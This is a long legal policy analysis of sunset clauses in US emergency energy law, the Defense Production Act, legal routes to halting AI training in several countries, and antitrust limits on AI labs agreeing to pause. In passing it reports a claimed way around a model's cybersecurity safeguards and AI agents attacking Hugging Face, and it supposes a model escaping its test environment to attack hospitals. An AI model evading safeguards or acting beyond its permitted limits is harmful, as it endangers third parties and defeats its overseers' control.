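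Congress never renewed the president's power to prepare national plans for saving and rationing energy. The act of 2 July 1985 stated that this power had expired on 30 June. The United States therefore lost its federal power to restrain demand in 1985, although the expired provisions stayed in the statute until Congress repealed them in November 2000. The 1994 House bill had proposed removing them.

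### Eight months without a drawdown power

The House debated renewal in September 1997, the day before the powers were due to expire, and nobody in the debate opposed it. According to the Congressional Record's *Extending Certain Programs Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, Representative Mike Crapo told the House that the bill would assure the president's authority to draw down the reserve in an emergency and let US oil companies work with the IEA without breaking antitrust law.

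The two chambers disagreed about how long the renewal should last. Crapo and his colleague Dan Schaefer wanted to renew the powers for only one year at a time until the government stopped selling reserve oil to raise money. Congress had ordered three such sales in less than three years and was considering a fourth. The president's budget proposed selling 50 million barrels to raise a further $1.1 billion. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources had proposed renewing the reserve's powers until 2000 and the IEA powers until 2002. Its bill also covered other matters, such as Hawaii's right to buy reserve oil on special terms.

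The House passed its bill on 29 September and the Senate passed a different version on 30 September. According to the legislative history in *Public Law 105-177* (U.S. Congress, 1998), the bill then went back to the House in November, the Senate in February and the House again in May. The final act renewed both sets of powers until September 1999.

During those eight months, the president could not lawfully have ordered an emergency drawdown under EPCA, although Congress could still order sales to fund the budget through separate appropriations acts. In February 1998 the United States came close to bombing Iraq over weapons inspections. If a war had cut Gulf exports, the president would have had to ask Congress to settle its disagreement before he could sell any oil from the reserve. Oil was cheap and plentiful that winter, so the lapse did no visible harm.

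As the Senate committee noted, the treaty requires IEA members to maintain the legal authority for their governments and companies to take part in oil sharing. Like the duty to hold stocks, this duty applies even when there is no shortage, so the United States failed to meet it throughout the lapse.

Companies themselves risked being sued, because section 252 gives no immunity for acts after the law expires and the 1998 renewal had no clause covering the months before it. A company sued over an IEA meeting in January 1998 could have argued that Congress, by changing "1997" to "1999", had rewritten the law as if it had never expired, but that would have been a weak defense against a claim for triple damages. US companies had refused to take part without protection, so during each gap most probably stayed away from joint IEA meetings or spoke only with their own government.

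The renewal also added section 154(f), the limit on the purposes of drawdowns that casts doubt on the Energy Department's loan of 172 million barrels in 2026. The clause's history slightly helps the department's case, because Congress wrote it after several years of arguments about selling oil to fund the budget, and no one had objected to exchanges. But the wording is general, and a court might not look beyond it.

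### The release of September 2000

The next long gap began on 31 March 2000, and this time the government released oil. On 22 September President Clinton directed the Energy Department to lend 30 million barrels to companies, which would return slightly more the following year. He cited low stocks of heating oil before the winter. Opponents called the loan an attempt to help Vice President Al Gore in the November election.

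The department reads EPCA as allowing oil exchanges without a presidential finding. That did not solve the problem of the lapse, because the power to exchange oil was also in the act's first title, and the expiry clause applied to all authority in that title.

The government's best argument was that Congress had kept funding the reserve. The GAO generally accepts that an agency can keep running a programme if Congress funds it after the authorisation for that funding has expired. This is a good basis for paying guards and maintaining pumps, but a weaker one for lending 30 million barrels of public oil, because the power to act had expired as well as the permission to spend. No court ruled on the question, and Congress restored the powers 48 days after Clinton's announcement without reversing the loan.

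A determined government may therefore be able to act despite a lapse, provided the people it deals with benefit. Companies that wanted to borrow oil had no reason to question the department's authority, but a refiner ordered to ship its own oil abroad would have had good reason to challenge it.

### Permanent powers from 2005

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, signed on 8 August, made the powers in both titles permanent by removing their expiry dates. The reserve powers had been due to expire on 30 September 2008, so Congress acted three years early. Hurricane Katrina struck three weeks after the signing, but the powers would have been in force then even without the Act.

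Since then the president has not needed Congress to renew the law before selling oil in a crisis. The disadvantage is that Congress has had less reason to review the law. Congress last amended section 252 in 1998, so its unclear wording on industry stocks remains.

Congress amended section 251 in 1982 and again in 1998, but both times it left the reference to an expired statute in place.

### The Defense Production Act

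The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct industrial supplies for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that it already applies to AI. Most of the act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In the first renewal, in 1953, Congress dropped four of the original seven sets of powers, including those to requisition property and to control prices and wages.

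The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush had to rely on older statutes to give military orders priority.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed again on 30 September 2025, when the government shut down because Congress had not passed a funding bill. The House had included an extension of the DPA in that bill, so the renewal of an emergency power depended on an unrelated budget dispute. During the lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority status or add that status to existing ones. Work continued under contracts already signed. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, reported that one award had to wait until Congress renewed the act.

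In November 2025, Congress extended the Defense Production Act to 30 January 2026. In December it used the annual defense bill to extend the act again, to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The act, the main US industrial emergency law, had about six months left when the IEA's record oil release took place, but the release did not depend on it.

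Congress renewed the DPA before the September deadline, but only briefly. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a stopgap act on 2 September that provides funding until 11 December 2026 and extends a broad range of programmes. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among them. The bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has a section extending the DPA, almost certainly to 11 December, since the neighbouring sections use that date.

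Trump has used the act since, invoking it on 22 October to offer financial incentives for oil production, refining, pipelines and fuel storage, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and limit the power to demand priority to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that government funding and several major authorizations also run out on 11 December. The annual defense bill, which included the DPA extension in 2025, has stalled in the Senate.

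### Sunset clauses against permanent powers

The strongest argument for a sunset clause is that it lets Congress withdraw a power by doing nothing. To withdraw a permanent power, Congress must pass a repeal, which the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an expiring power has to accept conditions. A sunset clause matters most for powers over private firms, because a president may come to use those powers in ways Congress did not foresee.

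Congress has used this leverage to drop the DPA's price controls in 1953, restrict oil sharing in 1982 and limit the purposes of drawdowns in 1998. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also lists changes that widened the DPA, such as making energy a strategic material. The 1998 widening of section 252, which let companies advise on stock releases, also came in a renewal.

However, a deadline does not guarantee careful scrutiny. Seven of the nine acts of 1979–1982 left the rest of section 252 unchanged, and Congress passed most of them on the last possible day. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a short extension gives members more time to consider amendments, while a five- or six-year extension reduces legislative work. In practice, Congress has often followed one short extension with another.

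A sunset clause also makes a promise to other governments less reliable. If IEA members know that American powers may lapse whenever Congress has a dispute about something else, they have less reason to count on American oil. Companies have the same problem when their legal protection can expire. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a 2015 law that protects firms when they share information about cyberattacks. Its ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026, which shows that a long term postpones the problem without removing it. In November, 35 business associations asked for another ten years, arguing that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty.

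Whether a power should expire depends on what it does. The power to sell the government's own oil should be permanent, because a sale takes nothing from anyone and a lapse could prevent the government from keeping an international commitment. Antitrust protection should also be permanent, because a lapse exposes companies to liability for doing what governments asked, and the attorney general can already revoke approval of any plan. The power to compel private firms should have an expiry date, provided that date cannot fall during an emergency.

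### Options between the two

The DPA already combines permanent and temporary powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), four of the act's sections have no expiry date, including the one on voluntary agreements between companies. In the 2025 lapse, the government lost its power to demand priority for its orders, but the legal basis for approved cooperation between companies remained.

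The act also has a savings clause, which keeps existing contracts and orders valid after expiry. Under such a clause, a company could still collect oil it had bought before a drawdown power lapsed, but the government could not use the lapsed power to respond to a new shortage.

A legislature could instead require itself to vote on a permanent power at regular intervals, with the power continuing if no vote takes place. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house to consider every six months whether to end a declared emergency, but Congress ignored the requirement for decades.

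The power can also last as long as the treaty, ending a fixed time after the country withdraws. This guarantees that the government never owes a duty it has no power to perform. It provides no regular review, however, so it works best for narrow powers that apply only when the treaty's emergency procedure is active.

For powers over private firms, the most useful option is an expiry date that is automatically extended if it would fall during an emergency. Suppose the power to order oil sharing expires on 30 September, and the president determines on 10 September that the treaty requires sharing. The determination can last up to 90 days, until 9 December. An ordinary sunset clause would end the power 20 days into the emergency, while oil was still being shipped, but automatic extension would keep it in force until the emergency ended.

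Presidents could easily prolong their own powers by prolonging the emergency. They have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since President Carter declared it in November 1979. The clause should therefore require the IEA's sharing system to be active as well, which a president cannot arrange alone. It should also set a time limit, for instance 180 days after the original expiry date. In the example, the power could then continue until 29 March at the latest, and Congress would have six months to decide whether to renew it.

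## Which existing laws could stop AI training

The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China have no law made to stop AI training. If they agreed to halt it, each would have to rely on a law made for another purpose. The US government has already done this for AI models that were in use. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, which then switched off its two newest models.

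### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was ordered to cut off all foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

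This was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without a draft rule or public comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The June letter was far broader, covering everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign engineers in the United States.

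Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around the safeguards that stopped Fable from doing dangerous cybersecurity work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

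On 26 June a second letter exempted listed organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that before the withdrawal Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

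### The legal objections

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows "is-informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

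The second provision fits the order badly, because the order also covered people from friendly countries who had no link to any military. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner worldwide on that basis.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside its controls if no software or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote use, which suggests members thought existing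 law did not cover it.

The department could reply that access to a model can leak its abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner that version as a release of the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a different defence, that some individual answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, but the letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answer.

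In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve is-informed letters. This fairly describes how such letters usually work, but it does not fully answer the members, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology section, which has its own procedure.

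Kessler also defended the substance of the order, saying it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not, as one newspaper had suggested, on a complaint from Amazon's chief executive. A practical defence is that Congress had given the government no other quick way to restrict a model it thought dangerous. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

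No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send a similar letter again, and the same questions would still be unanswered. Its legal position would be strongest if it controlled only the weights.

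### Fast, but aimed at access

The order took effect on a Friday evening and worked the same night, faster than any oil release described earlier. But it went to one company, which ran the service itself and chose to comply before arguing. It is also unclear when officials first became worried. The members of Congress asked for that date, because the response was not quick if officials waited weeks before writing.

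The order covered the use of finished models. An export control applies when something goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. If an American company trains a model on its own computers in Texas, and only Americans handle the weights, it exports nothing. Lutnick's letter named Fable and Mythos but did not stop Anthropic from training their successors.

An is-informed letter could come closest to halting training by banning a developer from sharing an unfinished model's weights with foreign employees. Many AI researchers are foreign, so this might badly disrupt a run, but the remaining staff could still continue it. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban would also exclude some of the people needed to fix safety problems. Enforcement would also be harder than for a public model, because customers notice immediately when a public model disappears, while a training run looks much the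 same from outside a data centre as any other heavy computing.

The letter also affected companies that did not receive one. On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit powerful models for government review before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, stresses that this review is voluntary, and the executive order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Yet on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of another letter has made the system voluntary in name only. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) more cautiously describes a shift towards oversight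 through existing powers and informal coordination.

A president could use the same pressure to ask companies to stop training, and some would probably agree. But a company that refused would face only the threat of a letter that does not cover domestic training. Other governments would have little reason to rely on a halt that depended on private conversations in Washington.

### The Defense Production Act

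The Defense Production Act looks more promising because it applies to domestic industry. The president can require companies to accept contracts and put government orders first, and can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities". A lawyer defending a halt would argue that training runs need computing services and data centres, so the president can stop runs above a certain size by allocating them none.

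During the Korean War, the US government used its allocation power under the Defense Production Act to ration copper and aluminium, which meant refusing them to some civilian factories. The act's definition of national defense now includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for human-caused disasters. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that the government could in theory allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work.

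The government could also try to stop a training run by filling a company's computers with government work. Suppose it orders the company to use 100,000 chips full-time to search federal software for security flaws. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 30 days of this work would cost $144 million and leave the company no capacity for its training run. The order would look like ordinary procurement, but if officials admitted that its purpose was to stop the run, a court might question whether the government needed the work.

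Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues against using the act in this way because its text and history show that Congress wanted to ensure that essential goods were available for national defense. A halt would do the opposite by keeping anyone from using the computers for training. Section 101(b) also forbids the president to use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced chips may well be scarce and essential, but a president who wanted them left unused could hardly claim that the armed forces needed them.

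Past use of the Defense Production Act offers little precedent for halting AI training. Rozenshtein's article on the act and Anthropic cites former military appeals judge James Baker's finding that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, but to make the company supply its model for military use without its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In October the administration used the act to raise fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026)). A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably reject a halt based on the allocation power, since Congress never mentioned anything like it.

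The act is more useful for finding out who is training what. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to administer the act or to study an industry's capabilities. President Biden used the act in October 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

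Mehra thinks Biden exceeded his power, since the reports had little to do with producing anything for defense. The Institute for Law & AI found that argument weak, but acknowledged that the government had normally used section 705 for one-off surveys rather than permanent reporting. A new president could probably defend a survey of current training runs. The survey would not stop any runs, but officials cannot enforce a halt without knowing which companies are training models. All of this would require the act to remain in force beyond 11 December 2026.

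### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA, the emergency law at issue in the tariff case, requires both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property concerned. AI companies have many foreign connections, including customers, investors and chips made in Taiwan. If a Chinese company rented American computers to train a model, the president could very likely prohibit the contract.

The government has already used the size of a training run as a legal threshold under IEEPA. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report deals that could let those customers train powerful models for malicious hacking.

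The government would find it much harder to use IEEPA against an American company training a model on its own chips. Any foreign investors normally own shares in the company rather than its computers. The threat would come from a model built in the United States, not from abroad. IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers model weights. After the tariff ruling of February 2026, the government would struggle to persuade the Supreme Court that a general power to "regulate" foreign-linked property lets it shut down a domestic activity.

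Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close certain radio stations and electronic devices in a declared national emergency. Almost any computer emits radio waves in the range the section covers, so supporters of a halt could argue that it applies to data centres. But the section also requires that the device be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was presumably thinking of enemy bombers following a radio signal, and no president has used the section to shut down computers. A court would probably strike down a halt based on this section.

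### Controls on chips and cloud computing

Export controls cannot easily stop American training, but they already restrict training abroad. On 26 August 2022 the Commerce Department told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that exporting certain chips to China and Russia now required a licence. It issued general rules that October. In October 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned its chips to stay within the rules, the department tightened the rules and waived the usual 30-day wait, so the changes took effect within days.

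Some of these controls depend on what the buyer will do. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* describes "catch-all" controls, which since the early 1990s have covered widely available items with dangerous uses. In May 2025 the department warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows a customer will use chips to train AI models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. US export law therefore addresses training directly, but only for particular users and purposes.

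As part of a coordinated halt, the department could refuse new licences for countries that did not take part. It could not switch off chips that buyers had already installed, so a company with enough chips could finish its training run, although denying it spare parts and maintenance would slow the run over months. Renting is another gap, because a foreign company can use American chips through a cloud service without importing them. The department's older opinions suggest that this remote use, like access to Fable, is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close much of that gap if the Senate passed it.

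### Electricity, permits and federal contracts

Large training runs need as much electricity as a city, so a government might try to stop them by restricting their power supply. During a severe shortage, the Energy Department could plausibly use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to send power to hospitals instead of data centres. Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to cut their consumption when the grid operator has to impose blackouts.

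Electricity emergency laws allow officials to cut off a data centre's power, as a halt would require, but they are written for electricity shortages. If the grid has plenty of power, disconnecting one customer because of the software it runs has no connection with the emergency that the statute describes. Many large data centres also have their own generators, so disconnecting them from the grid might not stop training.

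Permitting laws would take longer to affect AI training. States and counties approve buildings and issue air pollution permits for generators, so they can delay new data centres, but a training run in a finished building needs no new permit. To withdraw an existing permit, an official would have to show a breach of its terms, and air quality law does not cover the dangers of an AI model.

As a customer, the federal government can also add safety conditions to its contracts, including a duty to stop training on request, but a company can avoid them by giving up the contract. In February and March 2026, the government took harsher measures against Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its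 products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The court described the government's evidence for these steps as "slim". Such measures punish a company but do not order it to stop training.

The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to undoing a training run. In several settlements over illegally collected data, it made companies delete the models they had built with that data. The commission had to bring a separate case against each company, and the cases concerned violations of consumer law that had already happened. It has no power to order a whole industry to stop on the same day.

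A bill before the U.S. Congress records Senate testimony from 2023 that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier AI. That still seems right for training inside the United States.

### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and test a model. If testing raises serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

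The act is ambiguous about training. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which seems to rule out an order to stop a training run. But makers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks that come from developing them, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the act's computing threshold, which can be before training ends. In guidance from 2025, the Commission treated a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run.

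The Commission could therefore argue that a company already selling a powerful model in the EU must manage the dangers of training a new version of it. That is a reasonable argument for demanding safeguards or information but a weak one for ordering a complete stop, because the act's strongest measures all concern a model's presence on the market. The Commission would have little power over a company that trained a model in Arizona and kept it out of Europe.

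The Commission would also be slow. It may begin with a formal dialogue and must hear the company before imposing a fine, and the company can ask the EU courts to suspend a decision. The act sets no deadline like the 48 hours in the IEA treaty.

### Britain's general emergency law

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement and cannot order companies to do anything. In a crisis, ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

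The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency broadly, as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the United Kingdom, even if it happens abroad. In an emergency, the King in Council, or a senior minister if there is no time for that, can make regulations that prohibit "specified activities". The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, existing law must be inadequate, and the regulations must be proportionate. They last at most 30 days, even with Parliament's approval, but ministers can make new ones.

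If a model in training had broken out of its test environment and was attacking British hospitals, a minister could very likely order the developer to stop the run. But to order a precautionary halt, ministers would have to show that serious damage from the run was "about to occur", even though it had so far harmed nobody and experts disagreed about whether it ever would. A promise to other governments would not meet that test by itself, because the act's triggers do not include international agreements.

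The act also has weak penalties, since offences created by its regulations can carry no more than three months in prison. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its computers may be elsewhere. Ministers could probably stop staff in London from directing a training run, but could not switch off a data centre in another country. Ministers did not use the act's emergency powers even for COVID-19, so courts have had little chance to settle such questions.

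### China's administrative powers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public. Regulators can order a company to suspend such a service, but the rules expressly exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. On paper, China has much the same gap as the EU.

The gap matters less in practice, because Chinese officials can act by instructing companies, state-owned utilities and local governments. Their campaign against bitcoin mining is the nearest precedent anywhere for shutting down large computing centres. In June 2021 authorities in Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share of bitcoin's computing power fell from more than 40 per cent to almost nothing by July.

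By September it was back to about a fifth, apparently because some miners had carried on in secret. AI training would be harder to hide than bitcoin mining, since a large run needs thousands of advanced chips in one place or closely linked. But local officials who had invested in a data centre might help its owner hide a run, as some may have done with bitcoin mines.

A bigger problem for other governments is that they cannot tell from Chinese law when Beijing would use this power or how long a halt would last. Officials could quietly begin a halt within days and end it just as quietly. Other parties to an agreement would need inspections, because they could learn little from a Chinese statute about what was happening.

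### Five questions for each power

The table puts the five questions from the flood example to each of the main powers.

| Power | Who pulls the trigger? | Whom does it bind? | What can it command? | How fast? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Commerce Department | The company named | No exports or releases to foreigners without a licence, but domestic training can continue | Hours | Until withdrawn |
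| US chip export controls | Commerce Department | Sellers and users of controlled chips | No new chips for certain buyers, but installed chips keep running | Days | Until changed |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | President | US companies | Redirecting computing, while a halt is doubtful | Days, then lawsuits | Act expires 11 December 2026 |
| Defense Production Act, information | President | US companies | Reports on training runs | About 90 days in 2023–2024 | Act expires 11 December 2026 |
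| IEEPA | President, after declaring an emergency | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Blocking foreign-linked deals, including some rented computing | Days | One year, renewable |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Department | Mainly power companies | Redirecting electricity in a shortage | Same day | Temporary, usually up to 90 days at a time |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Companies offering models in the EU | Safeguards, restrictions on sale or withdrawal of a model | Probably months | Until lifted |
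| UK Civil Contingencies Act | King in Council or a senior minister | People and companies in the UK | Stopping specified activities, if serious damage is imminent | Same day | 7 days, or 30 with Parliament's approval |
| Chinese administrative orders | Central or provincial authorities | Companies in China | In practice a full halt, including cutting off power | Days | Until officials lift them |

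## Whether AI companies may lawfully agree to pause

No Western government has clear power to order a precautionary halt to AI training within its borders, so AI companies might try to arrange one among themselves. In the United States, the first obstacle would be antitrust law.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most business contracts, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. In most cases they apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that once the plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court does not consider the reasons for it. Price fixing, market division and output restrictions are normally illegal per se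 because they almost always hurt customers.

An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to make, develop or sell less. If the only three makers of a medicine agree to close their factories for six months, they break the law even if they say their workers need a rest. A pause in AI development has the same form, since rivals agree not to release better products for a time.

The Justice Department can prosecute such an agreement as a crime, and state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and private customers can sue.

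### Three ways to arrange a pause

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), written after Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, applies antitrust law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models and related research. Other developers are warned and do the same. They resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

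The legal risk depends on how the companies commit to pausing. Suppose company A finds that its unfinished model can plan an attack on a power grid, while companies B and C are training similar models.

In a purely voluntary pause, A stops and publishes its reasons, and B and C decide for themselves whether to follow. The antitrust risk is low because section 1 requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove one. OpenAI acted much like A in the summer of 2026. It paused some of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The practical weakness is that B and C may carry on and overtake A.

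Alternatively, A, B and C could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. If A's model fails a test, the auditor tells B and C, whose contracts oblige them to stop as well. Felstead finds this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But one company's failure still cuts the others' output, and separate contracts give limited protection against a finding of conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors who had each accepted the same terms from a cinema operator, knowing that it had asked the others too.

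A formal agreement, in which the three companies promise one another to test, warn and stop, carries the highest legal risk. Felstead thinks a court could well treat it as an output restriction and hold it illegal per se.

### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

Before it trusts its rivals to stop, a company will want written commitments, prompt warnings, inspections and penalties for breaking the deal. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Ordinary cartels need to catch cheats too, so judges are used to seeing monitoring and penalties as signs of collusion.

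Companies can face a lawsuit even without a written agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and saying that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown and said that his company would not wait for an exemption. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models.

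Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response as acceptance, and argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

The suit may fail, because two executives can share an opinion without making an agreement, and because it will be hard to show what customers lost if models improved more slowly. But within days of a public request for legal protection, the plaintiffs were using that request as evidence against the companies that might need the protection.

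### Whether safety is a defence

Companies would naturally argue that they had agreed to pause to prevent a catastrophe. The main precedent against this defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to compete on price, which the society argued would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and that a defendant could not ask judges to decide otherwise for one profession.

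An AI company that says racing makes developers careless makes nearly the same argument. The ruling would weaken the company's case even under the rule of reason, which counts only benefits to competition.

The companies would still have some arguments. Courts have declined to apply the per se rule when they had little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist without joint rules, as in a sports league. A company could also say that testing makes its product better, a benefit that counts under antitrust law. And an AI disaster could harm people who had never used the model, whereas the engineers' clients had chosen their engineers.

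These arguments seem plausible for a 30-day delay while companies fix a known flaw, but much weaker for an open-ended halt to all large training runs. Even a company that expected to win might face years of litigation and a claim for triple damages.

### Is antitrust an excuse?

Many people doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that they wanted rules that would keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar criticism. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". By October the Trump administration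 was calling it "moat-digging", according to a headline (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

An agreement among companies to stop training would reasonably raise suspicion, because they could keep selling their existing models while saving the high cost of building new ones.

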